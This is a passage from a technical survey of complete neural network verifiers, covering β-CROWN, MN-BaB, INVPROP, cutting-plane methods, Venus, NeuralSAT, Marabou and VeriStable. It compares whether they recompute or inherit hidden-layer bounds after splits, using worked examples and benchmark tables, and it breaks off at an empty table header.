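Wang and colleagues compared complete verifiers on 100 properties for each of Base, Wide and Deep. For the other verifiers, they used the developers' published figures.

| Network | Verifier | Average time | Average subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | *Fast and Complete* | 695.0 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| Base | BaDNB | 309.3 s | 38,239 | 7% |
| Base | β-CROWN, BaBSR's splitting rule | 226.1 s | 509,609 | 6% |
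| Base | β-CROWN, BaDNB's splitting rule | 118.2 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| Wide | *Fast and Complete* | 495.9 s | 80,520 | 9% |
| Wide | BaDNB | 165.5 s | 11,214 | 4% |
| Wide | β-CROWN, BaBSR's splitting rule | 118.3 s | 217,691 | 3% |
| Wide | β-CROWN, BaDNB's splitting rule | 78.3 s | 116,913 | 2% |
| Deep | *Fast and Complete* | 105.6 s | 2,455 | 1% |
| Deep | BaDNB | 10.5 s | 368 | 0% |
| Deep | β-CROWN, BaBSR's splitting rule | 6.1 s | 205 | 0% |
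| Deep | β-CROWN, BaDNB's splitting rule | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

With either splitting rule, β-CROWN was faster than every earlier verifier in the comparison. α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on it, won the international competition for neural network verification that year.

BaDNB and β-CROWN both kept the root's hidden-layer bounds, so these results don't compare recomputing with inheriting. The two verifiers differ in how they bound the output, how tight their root bounds are, and which GPU they ran on. The results do show that a verifier could lead the field in 2021 without recomputing hidden-layer bounds after splits.

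The large subproblem counts on Base and Wide mostly reflect how fast the verifier ran. When Wang and colleagues ran it on a single processor core, it visited an average of 7,886 subproblems per property on Base instead of 208,018, and timed out on only one more property. On Deep, it averaged 41 subproblems per property on every machine.

This speed also made recomputing harder to justify. The GPU version takes about 0.57 milliseconds per subproblem on Base and 0.67 on Wide. In BaDNB's experiments, a plain CROWN update of the hidden-layer bounds took roughly 3.4 and 10.5 milliseconds on an older GPU. Even if the newer GPU runs that update three times as fast, r would be about 3 on Base and 6 on Wide. Freezing the bounds had enlarged BaDNB's completed trees by only about a sixth on Base and a third on Wide.

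That estimate is rough, and it assumes an update that ignores split constraints. An update with β′ would give tighter bounds and might shrink the trees more, but it would take longer. Nobody had published that comparison for β-CROWN, so the developers' remark about the computation required is the only direct evidence from this verifier.

### Fixed bounds as the default

The choice made for these experiments became the default in auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library behind α,β-CROWN. According to its *Bound Options* documentation, the library optimises only the last layer's bounds unless users turn off `fix_intermediate_layer_bounds`. Users who want the joint tuning of section 3.3 have to turn this option off.

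Sharing slopes within a layer is also optional in auto_LiRPA and is off by default. The documentation suggests it for very large models, where it saves memory but makes the bounds slightly looser.

In 2025, *Clip-and-Verify*, whose methods are now part of α,β-CROWN, reported that existing implementations fix hidden-layer bounds at initialisation and then optimise only the final layer's bounds. As in 2021, the reason is the amount of computation required. β-CROWN can in theory optimise hidden-layer bounds, but hidden neurons usually outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude, and updating all of them takes far more computation than the tighter relaxations justify.

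This judgement comes from the verifier's developers and agrees with the measurements from BaDNB. It applies to updating every hidden-layer bound by full bound propagation. *Clip-and-Verify* itself treats the frozen bounds as a weakness and tightens them using linear bounds the verifier has already stored.

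## 2022 to 2023: recomputing with constraints from other layers

In 2021, β-CROWN had multipliers that could tighten hidden-layer bounds after a split, but its developers did not use them for this during the search. In 2022, Ferrari and colleagues used such multipliers in MN-BaB, which recomputes hidden-layer bounds after every split and adds constraints that link several neurons. Split constraints and these multi-neuron constraints can tighten bounds only in the layers after them. INVPROP, from 2023, tightens a neuron's bounds using constraints on later layers or the output.

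### Constraints on several neurons at once

The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, so it can't express that two ReLU outputs are never large together. In the second small network, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ each range over [−2, 2]. The true maximum of ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is 2, but the triangles allow 3. The inequality ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ 2 is a multi-neuron constraint, a linear inequality on the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs in the same layer. MN-BaB computes such constraints with a method from PRIMA, an earlier verifier that does not branch.

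MN-BaB gives each of these constraints a multiplier γ ≥ 0, much as β-CROWN gives each split constraint a β. For the upper bound on c, this gives

c ≤ ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − 2.2 + γ(2 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)).

The added term is never negative for a real input, so the bound is valid. At γ = 0, the bound is 0.8, the same as CROWN's. At γ = 1, the ReLU terms cancel and the bound falls to −0.2, which shows that the ReLU on c is always off. The output is then 0.3, and the verifier proves the property without splitting.

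The constraint has a smaller effect if the verifier applies it only to the output bound. The range of c stays at [−2.2, 0.8], so the verifier still uses the root's bound, f ≥ 0.3 − (4/15)(ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)). Limiting the sum ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) to 2 instead of 3 raises the lower bound on f from −0.5 to −0.233. The verifier still has to split because this is negative.

In general, MN-BaB's backward pass reaches a ReLU layer with a lower bound of the form a·h + constant, where h holds the layer's outputs and z its inputs. It then takes three steps:

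1. It adds γᵀ(Ph + P̂z − p), where each row of Ph + P̂z ≤ p is one multi-neuron constraint.
2. It replaces each ReLU output with a line, using the tunable slopes α.
3. It adds βᵀSz for the split constraints, as β-CROWN does.

The coefficients of z are then (a + γᵀP)D + γᵀP̂ + βᵀS, where D holds the slopes of the lines. Setting γ = 0 gives the β-CROWN pass. MN-BaB tunes all three sets of parameters by gradient ascent. It computes every hidden-layer bound the same way, sharing parameters within each layer to save memory.

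### Which layers MN-BaB recomputes

After a split in layer k, MN-BaB recomputes the bounds in layers k + 1 and above. Layers up to k inherit their bounds, except for the split neuron's. Ferrari and colleagues explain that the inherited bounds do not change because MN-BaB bounds each neuron using only constraints on earlier layers.

This is true of MN-BaB's procedure but not of the exact bounds. In the first small network, it would keep the upper bound of 2 on z₂ after the split z₁ ≤ 0, although the true maximum falls to 1.5.

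Recomputing only the later layers after a split leaves MN-BaB's bounds as tight as if the same procedure had recomputed every layer. A layer's bounds can use only the splits in earlier layers, and MN-BaB recomputes the layer after each of those splits, whatever their order.

Ferrari and colleagues note that the method could also handle constraints on neurons in arbitrary layers if the verifier added them at the start of the backward pass, but MN-BaB doesn't do this.

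### Charging a split for the bounds it changes

MN-BaB must recompute more bounds after a split in an early layer, so its splitting rule divides each candidate's expected improvement by the computation needed for the new bounds. Ferrari and colleagues call this cost-adjusted branching.

The charge is the sum given earlier, 2dₖ₊₁Cₖ₊₁ + … + 2d_L C_L, which also includes two bounds for the output. For the network with five hidden layers of width 100, it works out as follows, in row-by-matrix products:

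| Layer of the split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 2,010 | 1,810 | 1,410 | 810 | 10 |

Suppose a neuron in layer 1 has an expected improvement of 0.30 and one in layer 4 has 0.15. Dividing each by its charge gives about 0.00015 and 0.00019, so the verifier splits the neuron in layer 4. It would instead split a neuron in layer 5 even if that neuron's expected improvement were only 0.002.

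The expected improvement can come from any splitting rule, including BaBSR's. MN-BaB also has its own rule, active constraint score branching (ACS). A constraint whose γ is positive after tuning is limiting the output bound. ACS therefore scores each neuron by summing the absolute values of its entries in γᵀP and γᵀP̂, which measure how strongly the bound depends on that neuron through the constraints. The verifier already has these values, so ACS needs no extra backward pass.

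Cost-adjusted branching counts only the computation needed for the next bounding step. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that a split also changes the computation needed further down the tree, but they found the one-step estimate good enough. The method is also biased against splits in early layers, because it penalizes them for recomputing later layers' bounds without counting the benefit. Both BaBSR and ACS score splits from the current hidden-layer bounds, so neither score includes the tighter bounds that recomputing will produce.

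### What the ablations measured

The main ablation uses two residual networks for CIFAR-10, ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B, which share an architecture with 10,340 hidden neurons. ResNet6-B was trained with stronger regularisation, which makes it easier to verify. Each version of MN-BaB had up to 600 seconds for each of 100 images. An adversarial attack found counterexamples for some images, so at most 75 can be verified on ResNet6-A and 71 on ResNet6-B.

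| Splitting rule | Multi-neuron constraints | ResNet6-A: verified | ResNet6-A: average time | ResNet6-B: verified | ResNet6-B: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | No | 30 | 0.4 s | 58 | 0.7 s |
| No splitting | Yes | 39 | 13.2 s | 61 | 4.1 s |
| BaBSR | No | 42 | 247.1 s | 61 | 78.3 s |
| BaBSR, cost-adjusted | No | 46 | 219.3 s | 63 | 64.9 s |
| BaDNB's rule | Yes | 45 | 239.7 s | 64 | 67.0 s |
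| BaBSR | Yes | 47 | 212.8 s | 63 | 65.5 s |
| BaBSR, cost-adjusted | Yes | 48 | 202.7 s | 65 | 51.1 s |
| ACS | Yes | 51 | 186.4 s | 65 | 52.0 s |
| ACS, cost-adjusted | Yes | 55 | 170.7 s | 67 | 37.8 s |

On ResNet6-A, multi-neuron constraints alone verified nine more images than the plain relaxation, in 13 seconds on average. Searching without these constraints verified 12 more, but took 247 seconds.

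Ferrari and colleagues report subproblem counts only as ratios. Multi-neuron constraints reduced the count 100- to 1,000-fold, and replacing BaBSR with ACS reduced it a further 10- to 100-fold. On ResNet6-A, ACS needed fewer subproblems than BaBSR for about three quarters of the properties. Adding the cost adjustment to ACS shortened the time on every property, by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The averages in the table show a smaller speedup because they include timeouts.

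The effect of the cost adjustment suggests that recomputing takes up much of MN-BaB's time. However, every configuration in the table recomputes hidden-layer bounds, so the ablation doesn't show whether recomputing is worthwhile.

A comparison with β-CROWN gives some indirect evidence. When Ferrari and colleagues ran β-CROWN on the same two networks, it verified 52 and 67 images, in 263.4 and 105.7 seconds on average. The full version of MN-BaB verified 55 and 67 in much less time. Without multi-neuron constraints, the version closest to β-CROWN, MN-BaB verified only 42 and 61 images with BaBSR's rule, and 46 and 63 with the cost adjustment. If β-CROWN ran with its usual frozen bounds, recomputing alone did not put MN-BaB ahead. The comparison can't show that recomputing was harmful, because the two verifiers also differ in code and splitting rule.

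### INVPROP and constraints on the output

In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), Kotha, Brix and colleagues reversed the usual problem. They wanted to enclose all the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs, such as the positions from which a neural controller would steer a drone into an obstacle. Here the input can be almost anything, so bounds computed from the input alone are nearly useless, and most of the information is in the output constraint.

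The INVPROP method also applies to robustness. A counterexample must satisfy f(x) ≤ 0, so a verifier can add this inequality as a constraint when it bounds hidden neurons. Planet did the same in 2017 with an LP solver, whereas INVPROP uses backward passes that run on a GPU.

On any counterexample, f is at most zero, so for a hidden value z and any multiplier λ ≥ 0,

z ≥ z + λf.

(The paper calls this multiplier γ, but it is different from the γ in MN-BaB.) The verifier starts a backward pass at the output with coefficient λ and adds z when the pass reaches that neuron's layer. With λ = 0, the result is an ordinary CROWN bound.

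In the first small network, f = 2.2 − h₃ and the root's output bound is −0.8. A counterexample needs h₃ ≥ 2.2, and the upper line for h₃ then gives z₃ ≥ 1.93. So the third ReLU must be on, which makes f equal to 2.2 − z₃. The upper lines for h₁ and h₂ turn this into f ≥ 0.7 − 1.5x₁. The lower bound on z₁ is therefore

z₁ ≥ 2x₁ + x₂ + λ(0.7 − 1.5x₁).

The minimum is −3 at λ = 0 and rises to −0.07 at λ = 4/3, where the terms in x₁ cancel. The same method raises the lower bound on z₂ from −2 to −0.53. Redrawing the triangles gives an output bound of −0.22, and a second round makes it positive. INVPROP thus proves the property without splitting, whereas the search with inherited bounds needed nine subproblems.

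INVPROP needs a second round because each layer's bounds now depend on the layers both before and after it, so a single sweep from the input to the output can't settle them all. It works from the last hidden layer back to the input and repeats until the bounds stop improving. On one control problem, Kotha and colleagues found that repeated rounds narrowed the hidden-layer bounds by about two orders of magnitude.

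This takes more computation than ordinary recomputing because a pass for a neuron in layer k has to start at the output instead of at that neuron. In the network with five hidden layers of width 100, every bound takes 5 row-by-matrix products, or 5,000 for one round over all hidden neurons, compared with 2,000 for an ordinary update after a first-layer split. Tuning λ and the slopes multiplies this by the number of steps. Kotha and colleagues list the growth in computation with depth as a limitation and suggest applying output constraints only to layers near the output.

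They did this on YOLO, an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, by adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and using it on the last two hidden layers. Of 464 properties, they left out the 348 that α,β-CROWN could prove within four seconds each without any tightening. On the remaining 116, with a limit of five minutes each, α,β-CROWN verified 48 and the version with INVPROP verified 54. The version with INVPROP was also faster on almost all of the solved properties.

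### Using a later split to tighten earlier layers

A split constraint is a linear inequality on a hidden neuron, and that neuron is the output of a shorter network. The argument for INVPROP therefore also applies to splits in layers after the neuron being bounded. MN-BaB and β-CROWN can't use these splits when computing hidden-layer bounds.

In the second small network, the subproblem c ≥ 0 contains no inputs, but the search with inherited bounds needed four more nodes below it to close it. At the root, c ≤ x₁ − 0.2, so for any multiplier λ ≥ 0 the split gives

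a ≥ x₁ + x₂ − λ(x₁ − 0.2).

Setting λ = 1 raises the lower bound on a from −2 to −0.8, and b improves by the same amount. Redrawing both triangles lowers the upper bound on c, which tightens a and b again:

| Round | Lower bound on a and b | Upper bound on c |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.37 |
| 2 | −0.26 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.18 |

After the third round, the upper bound on c contradicts c ≥ 0, so the verifier can prune the subproblem. The tree then has three nodes instead of seven.

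A split in a later layer doesn't always tighten earlier bounds. In the first small network, the root's relaxation was too loose for z₃ ≥ 0 to shrink the input box or for any choice of λ to raise the lower bound on z₁ above −3. Because the first round tightens no bounds, a second round wouldn't either.

Kotha and colleagues did not test this use. The branching they describe splits the input region instead of ReLUs, and their robustness experiments use the constraint on the output. They also don't specify whether α,β-CROWN repeated the tightening after each ReLU split, so their results can't show whether repeating it at every node is worth the time.

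### Cutting planes in the output bound

Another way to use constraints from several layers is to add them when computing the output bound and leave the hidden-layer bounds unchanged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN to do this in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that tightens the relaxation by removing only points that the real network cannot reach. It can combine ReLU inputs, ReLU outputs and on/off indicators from any layers. GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier in the backward pass, as MN-BaB does with its more limited constraints.

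CPLEX, a mixed-integer solver, generates the cuts on the CPU with its own branching turned off while the GPU carries out the search. It generates them only for the root problem, but they remain valid in every subproblem for the same reason that the root's hidden-layer bounds do.

GCP-CROWN's bounding formula takes the hidden-layer bounds l and u as given. The method uses β-CROWN's branch-and-bound algorithm and reduces to β-CROWN when there are no cuts, so it presumably also keeps the root's hidden-layer bounds during the search. Keeping them need not be a serious handicap, because a strong cut can make up for a loose hidden-layer bound, although such a cut is difficult to find. In the second small network, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ 2 raised the output bound only to −0.233, but ReLU(c) ≤ 0 is also a valid cut and would prove the property at once.

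GCP-CROWN solved all 300 properties on Base, Wide and Deep, averaging 4.1, 3.0 and 3.9 seconds respectively. β-CROWN had averaged 118.2, 78.3 and 5.7 seconds, but its five timeouts account for most of the difference on Base and Wide.

Zhang and colleagues also compared GCP-CROWN with MN-BaB and β-CROWN on smaller CIFAR-10 networks, using 200 images for each:

| Network | MN-BaB | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN |
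|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 42.5% in 68.3 s | 44.0% in 5.8 s | 48.5% in 9.8 s |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.0% in 37.7 s | 46.0% in 5.6 s | 48.5% in 5.7 s |
| CNN-A-Mix | 35.0% in 140.3 s | 41.5% in 49.6 s | 47.5% in 29.2 s |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 49.0% in 70.9 s | 50.5% in 5.9 s | 55.5% in 12.4 s |

MN-BaB, the only one of the three known to recompute hidden-layer bounds after splits, never verified more images than β-CROWN here, although it had a limit of 600 seconds per property. This result fits its developers' view that tighter but slower bounding is most useful on larger networks, but the verifiers differ in too many ways to attribute it to recomputing.

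CPLEX can't produce cuts in time for much larger networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces BICCOS, a method that derives cuts from the search itself. When the verifier prunes a subproblem, no counterexample can have the combination of ReLU phases on that subproblem's path. For instance, if it prunes the node with a ≤ 0 and c ≥ 0, then any counterexample with c on must also have a on. If p_a and p_c are 1 when their ReLUs are on and 0 when they are off, this is the cut p_c ≤ p_a.

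By itself, this cut doesn't help in the tree it came from, because every other subproblem there differs from the pruned one in at least one phase and so already satisfies the cut. BICCOS drops some of the less influential splits from the path and checks whether the remaining ones are still enough to prune the subproblem. If they are, the shorter combination gives a stronger cut that can help elsewhere in the tree. BICCOS can also grow several shallow trees before the main search and share cuts among them.

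BICCOS can pass information between branches because its cuts hold across the whole search, whereas a recomputed hidden-layer bound holds only in its own subproblem and that subproblem's descendants. The published BICCOS algorithm computes only an output bound for each new subproblem, and Zhou and colleagues use the same branch-and-bound algorithm as β-CROWN, so there is no sign that BICCOS updates other hidden-layer bounds after a split. *Clip-and-Verify* later combined BICCOS with such updates.

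On CNN-A-Adv, the basic version of BICCOS used an average of 18,614 subproblems on the harder properties, compared with 63,810 for β-CROWN. On CNN-A-Mix-4, the average rose from 1,566 with β-CROWN to 26,609 with BICCOS, possibly because BICCOS solved harder properties that β-CROWN did not solve. On a benchmark of large CIFAR-100 networks, where CPLEX found no cuts, the default version of BICCOS verified 125 properties, while β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN each verified 119.

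## 2019 to 2026: recomputing to find ReLUs whose phase is already decided

MN-BaB and BaBSR recompute hidden-layer bounds mainly to shrink relaxations and so raise the output bound. Recomputing can also show that a neuron's interval no longer crosses zero, which means the earlier splits imply its phase and it needs no split of its own. Verifiers that borrow from SAT solving or mixed-integer programming rely heavily on such implied phases.

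### What an implied phase saves

A search tree that splits on n unstable neurons has at most 2^n leaves, one for each phase pattern (a choice of on or off for every neuron). Each neuron that becomes stable halves this limit. With twenty unstable neurons the limit is 1,048,576 leaves, and stabilising five of them lowers it to 32,768.

Most searches end far below this limit. On Deep, a network with 6,756 ReLUs, β-CROWN needed an average of 41 subproblems. If only 300 of those ReLUs were unstable, there would be about 10^90 patterns, and we could learn almost nothing about the running time from halving that number.

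The saving depends on how the search would otherwise have handled the neuron. If it would have closed every subproblem without splitting the neuron, the implied phase saves no splits, although it still removes a triangle relaxation. If it would have split the neuron once and immediately found one half empty, the saving is two nodes. The saving approaches half the tree only if the search would have split the neuron at the end of nearly every path, or would have searched the impossible half without detecting that it was empty. In the second small network, inheriting bounds took 11 nodes, six of which came from splitting c after earlier splits had settled its phase.

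*Learning to Split* uses the worst case as a yardstick. It trains a program to choose splits by trial and error, and penalises each choice by

(splits made in the subtree) / (2^k − 1),

where k is the number of undecided neurons before the split. A subtree that closes after 31 splits gets a penalty of 0.03 if k is 10, but only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ if k is 50. With many undecided neurons, a good split and a bad one therefore get almost the same penalty.

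### One split that decides another neuron

*Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) introduced Venus, a verifier that looks for dependencies between pairs of neurons, where the phase of one forces the phase of the other. In the paper's example, two first-layer neurons p and q have inputs in [−1, 2] and [−2, 1], and a second-layer neuron r receives ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), which interval arithmetic bounds within [−1, 2]. If q is off, r receives ReLU(p) alone, which is never negative, so r must be on.

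For neurons in consecutive layers, Venus finds dependencies from bounds it already has. It takes the lower bound on r and subtracts the most negative contribution q can make, which gives −1 − (−1) = 0. The result isn't negative, so switching q off turns r on. A matching test on the upper bound shows when switching one neuron off also turns another off. Switching q on doesn't settle r's phase by this test, because q's output can still be anything from 0 to 1.

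Two neurons in the same layer need a different test. Venus sets one neuron's input to zero and bounds the other's, then repeats this with the neurons swapped. For instance, if both upper bounds are negative, the neurons can't be on at the same time.

Every dependency also works in reverse. If "q off" forces "r on", then "r off" forces "q on". The reverse direction is easy to overlook. *Learning to Split* gives an example with inputs x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1], and two neurons in the same layer, n₁ = 2x₁ and n₂ = x₁ − x₂. Requiring n₁ ≤ 0 makes x₁ ≤ 0, which forces n₂ off. In reverse, n₂ ≥ 0 means x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, which forces n₁ on, although the paper states that splitting on n₂ first leaves n₁ undecided in both halves. The order of the splits still matters, because the half n₁ ≤ 0 closes at once, while both halves of the split on n₂ contain counterexamples.

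A dependency between two neurons excludes one of their four joint phases, and so a quarter of all patterns, while an implied phase excludes half. These fractions measure the reduction in the number of patterns, not in running time.

### Bounds at the nodes of a mixed-integer solver

Venus hands its subproblems to a mixed-integer solver, which runs its own branch and bound. Each unstable ReLU gets an indicator δ, which is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on, and four constraints:

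h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ uδ,  h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

At each node, the solver lets the undecided indicators take any value from 0 to 1 and solves the resulting LP. Eliminating δ from the last two constraints gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper side of the triangle. Loose hidden-layer bounds therefore weaken these LPs just as they weaken BaBSR's. The bounds l and u are coefficients in the constraints, so every node inherits them unless the verifier changes the constraints during the search.

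Venus does this by adding cuts. At a solver node, it sets the outputs of the switched-off neurons to zero, recomputes the bounds of the undecided neurons, and looks for dependencies among them. Botoeva and colleagues look for dependencies during the solver's search because they are rarer at the root. Once several neurons are fixed, one more split is more likely to fix the phase of another.

In the example, the cut is 1 − δ_r ≤ δ_q, so δ_q = 0 forces δ_r = 1. For a dependency found deeper in the tree, Venus adds terms to the right-hand side that total 0 when all the phases on the path hold and at least 1 otherwise. This makes the cut valid everywhere, but it only excludes patterns below the node where Venus found the dependency. The published procedure adds these cuts without replacing l and u in the existing constraints, so it uses the recomputed bounds only to link phases, and the triangles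 keep their old size.

Botoeva and colleagues report that Venus was at least ten times faster than competing tools. Venus also splits the input region and uses tighter interval methods, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the dependencies alone. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes a later version of Venus that also uses dependencies to divide the problem into subproblems with fewer integer variables.

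### The loop in NeuralSAT

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, built NeuralSAT, which treats the phase of each ReLU as a true-or-false variable. Like Planet, it combines a SAT-style search with numerical reasoning about the network, but it derives hidden-layer bounds again for each new set of phases. The search repeats four steps:

1. **Decision.** NeuralSAT picks an undecided ReLU and guesses its phase.
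2. **Propagation.** It checks the rules it has learned so far. If a rule requires "a on or b on" and a is off, then b must be on.
3. **Deduction.** It looks for a contradiction between the phases and the property, and for further phases that the new bounds imply.
4. **Conflict.** If it finds a contradiction, it works out which decisions caused it, stores a rule against that combination, and goes back to an earlier decision.

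NeuralSAT recomputes hidden-layer bounds in its deduction step. An LP solver first checks whether any input satisfies the constraints of the neurons decided so far, then uses those constraints to tighten the input box. Bound propagation on the smaller box gives new output and hidden-layer bounds. If the output bound doesn't close the subproblem, NeuralSAT fixes the phase of each undecided neuron whose interval no longer crosses zero.

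In a worked example, x₁ lies in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−2, 2]. The two hidden neurons have inputs

v = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 and w = x₁ + x₂ − 1,

and NeuralSAT has to prove that ReLU(w) − ReLU(v) − 1 is never positive. It first guesses that w is off. The output is then at most −1, which is a contradiction with the search for a positive output, so NeuralSAT stores the rule "w on". Now x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ can't be negative. On this smaller box, v is at least 0.5. NeuralSAT concludes that v is on, without a split, and the output becomes 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. This completes the proof.

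The two neurons are in the same layer, so BaBSR's updates would have missed this. NeuralSAT finds it because it carries the split constraint back to the input before recomputing. This is quick with five inputs, but an image can have thousands, and each would need two LPs, one to minimise it and one to maximise it.

Implied phases also lead to more useful rules. In the final contradiction both v and w are on, but v followed from w, so NeuralSAT's rule includes only w. A rule with fewer neurons excludes more patterns. Learning rules from contradictions, which SAT researchers call clause learning, works best with restarts, in which the solver abandons its current decisions but keeps the rules. Duong and colleagues report that combining the two raised the number of verified problems by 53 per cent on a hard benchmark.

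### Marabou 2.0

Marabou, which began as a new implementation of Reluplex in 2019, follows a similar loop. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a component that recomputes bounds whenever the search reaches a new state, starting from the tightest bounds known there. By default it runs a CROWN-style pass, but users can choose interval arithmetic, LPs or mixed-integer programs instead. The search uses the new bounds immediately.

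Implied phases hold only below the node where the verifier derived them, so Marabou has to undo them when it backtracks. It stores bounds and phases in data structures that restore their earlier contents automatically. It also represents each split as a change to a variable's bounds, which avoids adding equations to its LP solver. In the developers' measurements, this more than halved the LP solver's running time.

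Marabou runs on CPUs and, by default, uses a convex solver at each node to look for a counterexample. A CROWN-style pass probably adds little time compared with that solver, as in BaBSR. The factor r in the break-even rule would then be close to 1, and recomputing would need to remove only a few nodes to be worthwhile.

Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 problems. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. But the comparison doesn't show how much recomputing contributes, because the early version already propagated symbolic bounds and almost every other part of the program had also changed.

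### VeriStable refines the neurons nearest to zero

VeriStable extends NeuralSAT with a slower, tighter method for a few selected neurons. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, call this stabilisation. After a decision and the propagation of stored rules, VeriStable may carry out these steps:

1. It computes quick bounds for all neurons by bound propagation and uses them to build a mixed-integer program with the current phases fixed.
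2. It ranks the undecided neurons by how close either of their bounds is to zero, and keeps the first k. In the experiments k is 64.
3. For each of these neurons, it uses the solver Gurobi to tighten the bound nearer to zero.
4. If the neuron is still unstable, it tightens the other bound too.

The ranking favours neurons that need only a small improvement to become stable. It does not depend on layer, and the program contains the whole network, so a split can also stabilise neurons in its own layer or in earlier ones.

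In the paper's example, bound propagation gives two second-layer neurons the intervals [−0.42, 0.16] and [−0.16, 0.9]. The solver raises the second neuron's lower bound to 0, which shows that the neuron is on, so its upper bound doesn't need tightening. For the first neuron, the solver lowers the upper bound to 0.09 and then raises the lower bound to −0.3. That neuron stays unstable, but its triangle is smaller. The output bound rises from −0.166 to −0.094, which is still negative, so the verifier still has to split, but it has three candidates instead of four.

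With k = 64, a call needs between 64 and 128 solver runs. At the speed of the LPs on Bunel and colleagues' reduced MNIST network, 128 runs would take 22 seconds on one core, or about a third of a second if spread evenly over the 64 cores that Duong and colleagues used. By comparison, updating all the hidden-layer bounds with CROWN took between 3 and 16 milliseconds per node in BaDNB's experiments. The solver times are rough estimates, because the networks and machines differ and integer variables can make each run slower. It is not entirely clear how VeriStable treats these variables, because Duong and colleagues define a mixed-integer program but describe Gurobi as an LP solver in this step.

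### What stabilisation gained

To find hard problems, Duong and colleagues generated 38 MNIST networks with 700 to 5,100 neurons, paired them with 16 robustness properties, and discarded every problem that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB solved within 200 seconds. Of the 90 problems left, they excluded 39 that no verifier could solve. The property holds in all 51 remaining problems. Each verifier had 900 seconds per problem.

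| Version | Solved, of 51 | Average time | Average time without timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s | 484 s |
| With stabilisation | 6 | 833 s | 333 s |
| With parallel search | 14 | 713 s | 220 s |
| With parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s | 423 s |
| With parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 s | 270 s |
| With all three | 48 | 330 s | 295 s |

The last column can be calculated from the others if each timeout counts as 900 seconds. Its rows cover different sets of problems, so it can increase just because a version solved harder problems.

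Stabilisation alone solved only two more problems. It solved 24 more when combined with parallel search, and 31 more when restarts were added too. Duong and colleagues explain that VeriStable processes up to 4,000 subproblems in parallel, which cover a larger share of the tree when stabilisation has made it narrower.

They also measured the time spent solving these programs during the search. Stabilisation took a share of the verification time that they call non-trivial but show only in a plot. It settled few neurons per call on average, though the number varied widely. It settled more neurons early in the search than later, which supports concentrating the time-consuming tightening near the root.

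NeuralSAT already recomputes hidden-layer bounds by bound propagation, so the gain in the ablation comes from tightening a few of them further with a solver. The ablation doesn't compare recomputing with inheriting.

Across all benchmarks, VeriStable verified 440 properties and α,β-CROWN verified 432. The whole difference comes from the new MNIST problems, where VeriStable verified 48 and α,β-CROWN verified 40. Each verified 392 on the existing competition benchmarks. The new set may favour VeriStable, because it excludes problems that α,β-CROWN solved quickly. If α,β-CROWN used its default of fixed hidden-layer bounds, it verified as many properties as VeriStable on the older benchmarks without recomputing those bounds.

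### Recent work on Marabou

Two recent papers add new methods to Marabou, and both keep recomputing bounds at every node. *Learning to Split*, from December 2025, replaces the splitting rule with a trained program. The program receives the current bounds and phase of every ReLU, so recomputed bounds also influence which neuron it splits next. On the ACAS safety properties, it timed out on 23 of 170 problems, compared with 25 for BaBSR's rule and 27 for the best of Marabou's other rules. The average time fell from 771 to 693 seconds. All the rules ran in the same solver, so the experiment tests the order of the splits and doesn't measure the value of recomputing.

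In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse results from earlier verification runs on the same network. They consider tasks that require many related queries, such as finding the largest ε for which a classifier is robust. When bound propagation closes a subproblem, their version of Marabou stores the ReLU phases on its path as a conflict. If no counterexample in a large input box has those phases, none in a smaller box inside it does either, so a run can inherit conflicts from any earlier run with a larger ε.

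At each node, Marabou first recomputes the bounds. It then gives a SAT solver the stored conflicts and every phase that the bounds have settled. The SAT solver may derive further phases or show that the subproblem is empty.

### Can stored conflicts replace recomputing?

In some cases a stored conflict gives the same result as recomputing. Suppose an earlier run on the second small network closed the subproblem with a ≤ 0 and c ≥ 0. In a later run on a smaller box, choosing a ≤ 0 implies that c is off, so the verifier can fix c's phase without a backward pass from c.

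But a conflict contains only phases, so it can't supply a smaller triangle for a neuron that stays unstable, and neither can Planet's check for implied phases. The first run also has no conflicts to inherit, and the verifier has to close a subproblem before it can store a conflict. Within a single tree, conflicts help only if the verifier shortens them, as BICCOS does. Elsaleh and colleagues store whole paths and leave shortening them to future work.

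Their results show that a few conflicts can still save considerable time:

| Task | Average time without reuse | Average time with reuse | Solved without reuse | Solved with reuse | Prunings and implied phases per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
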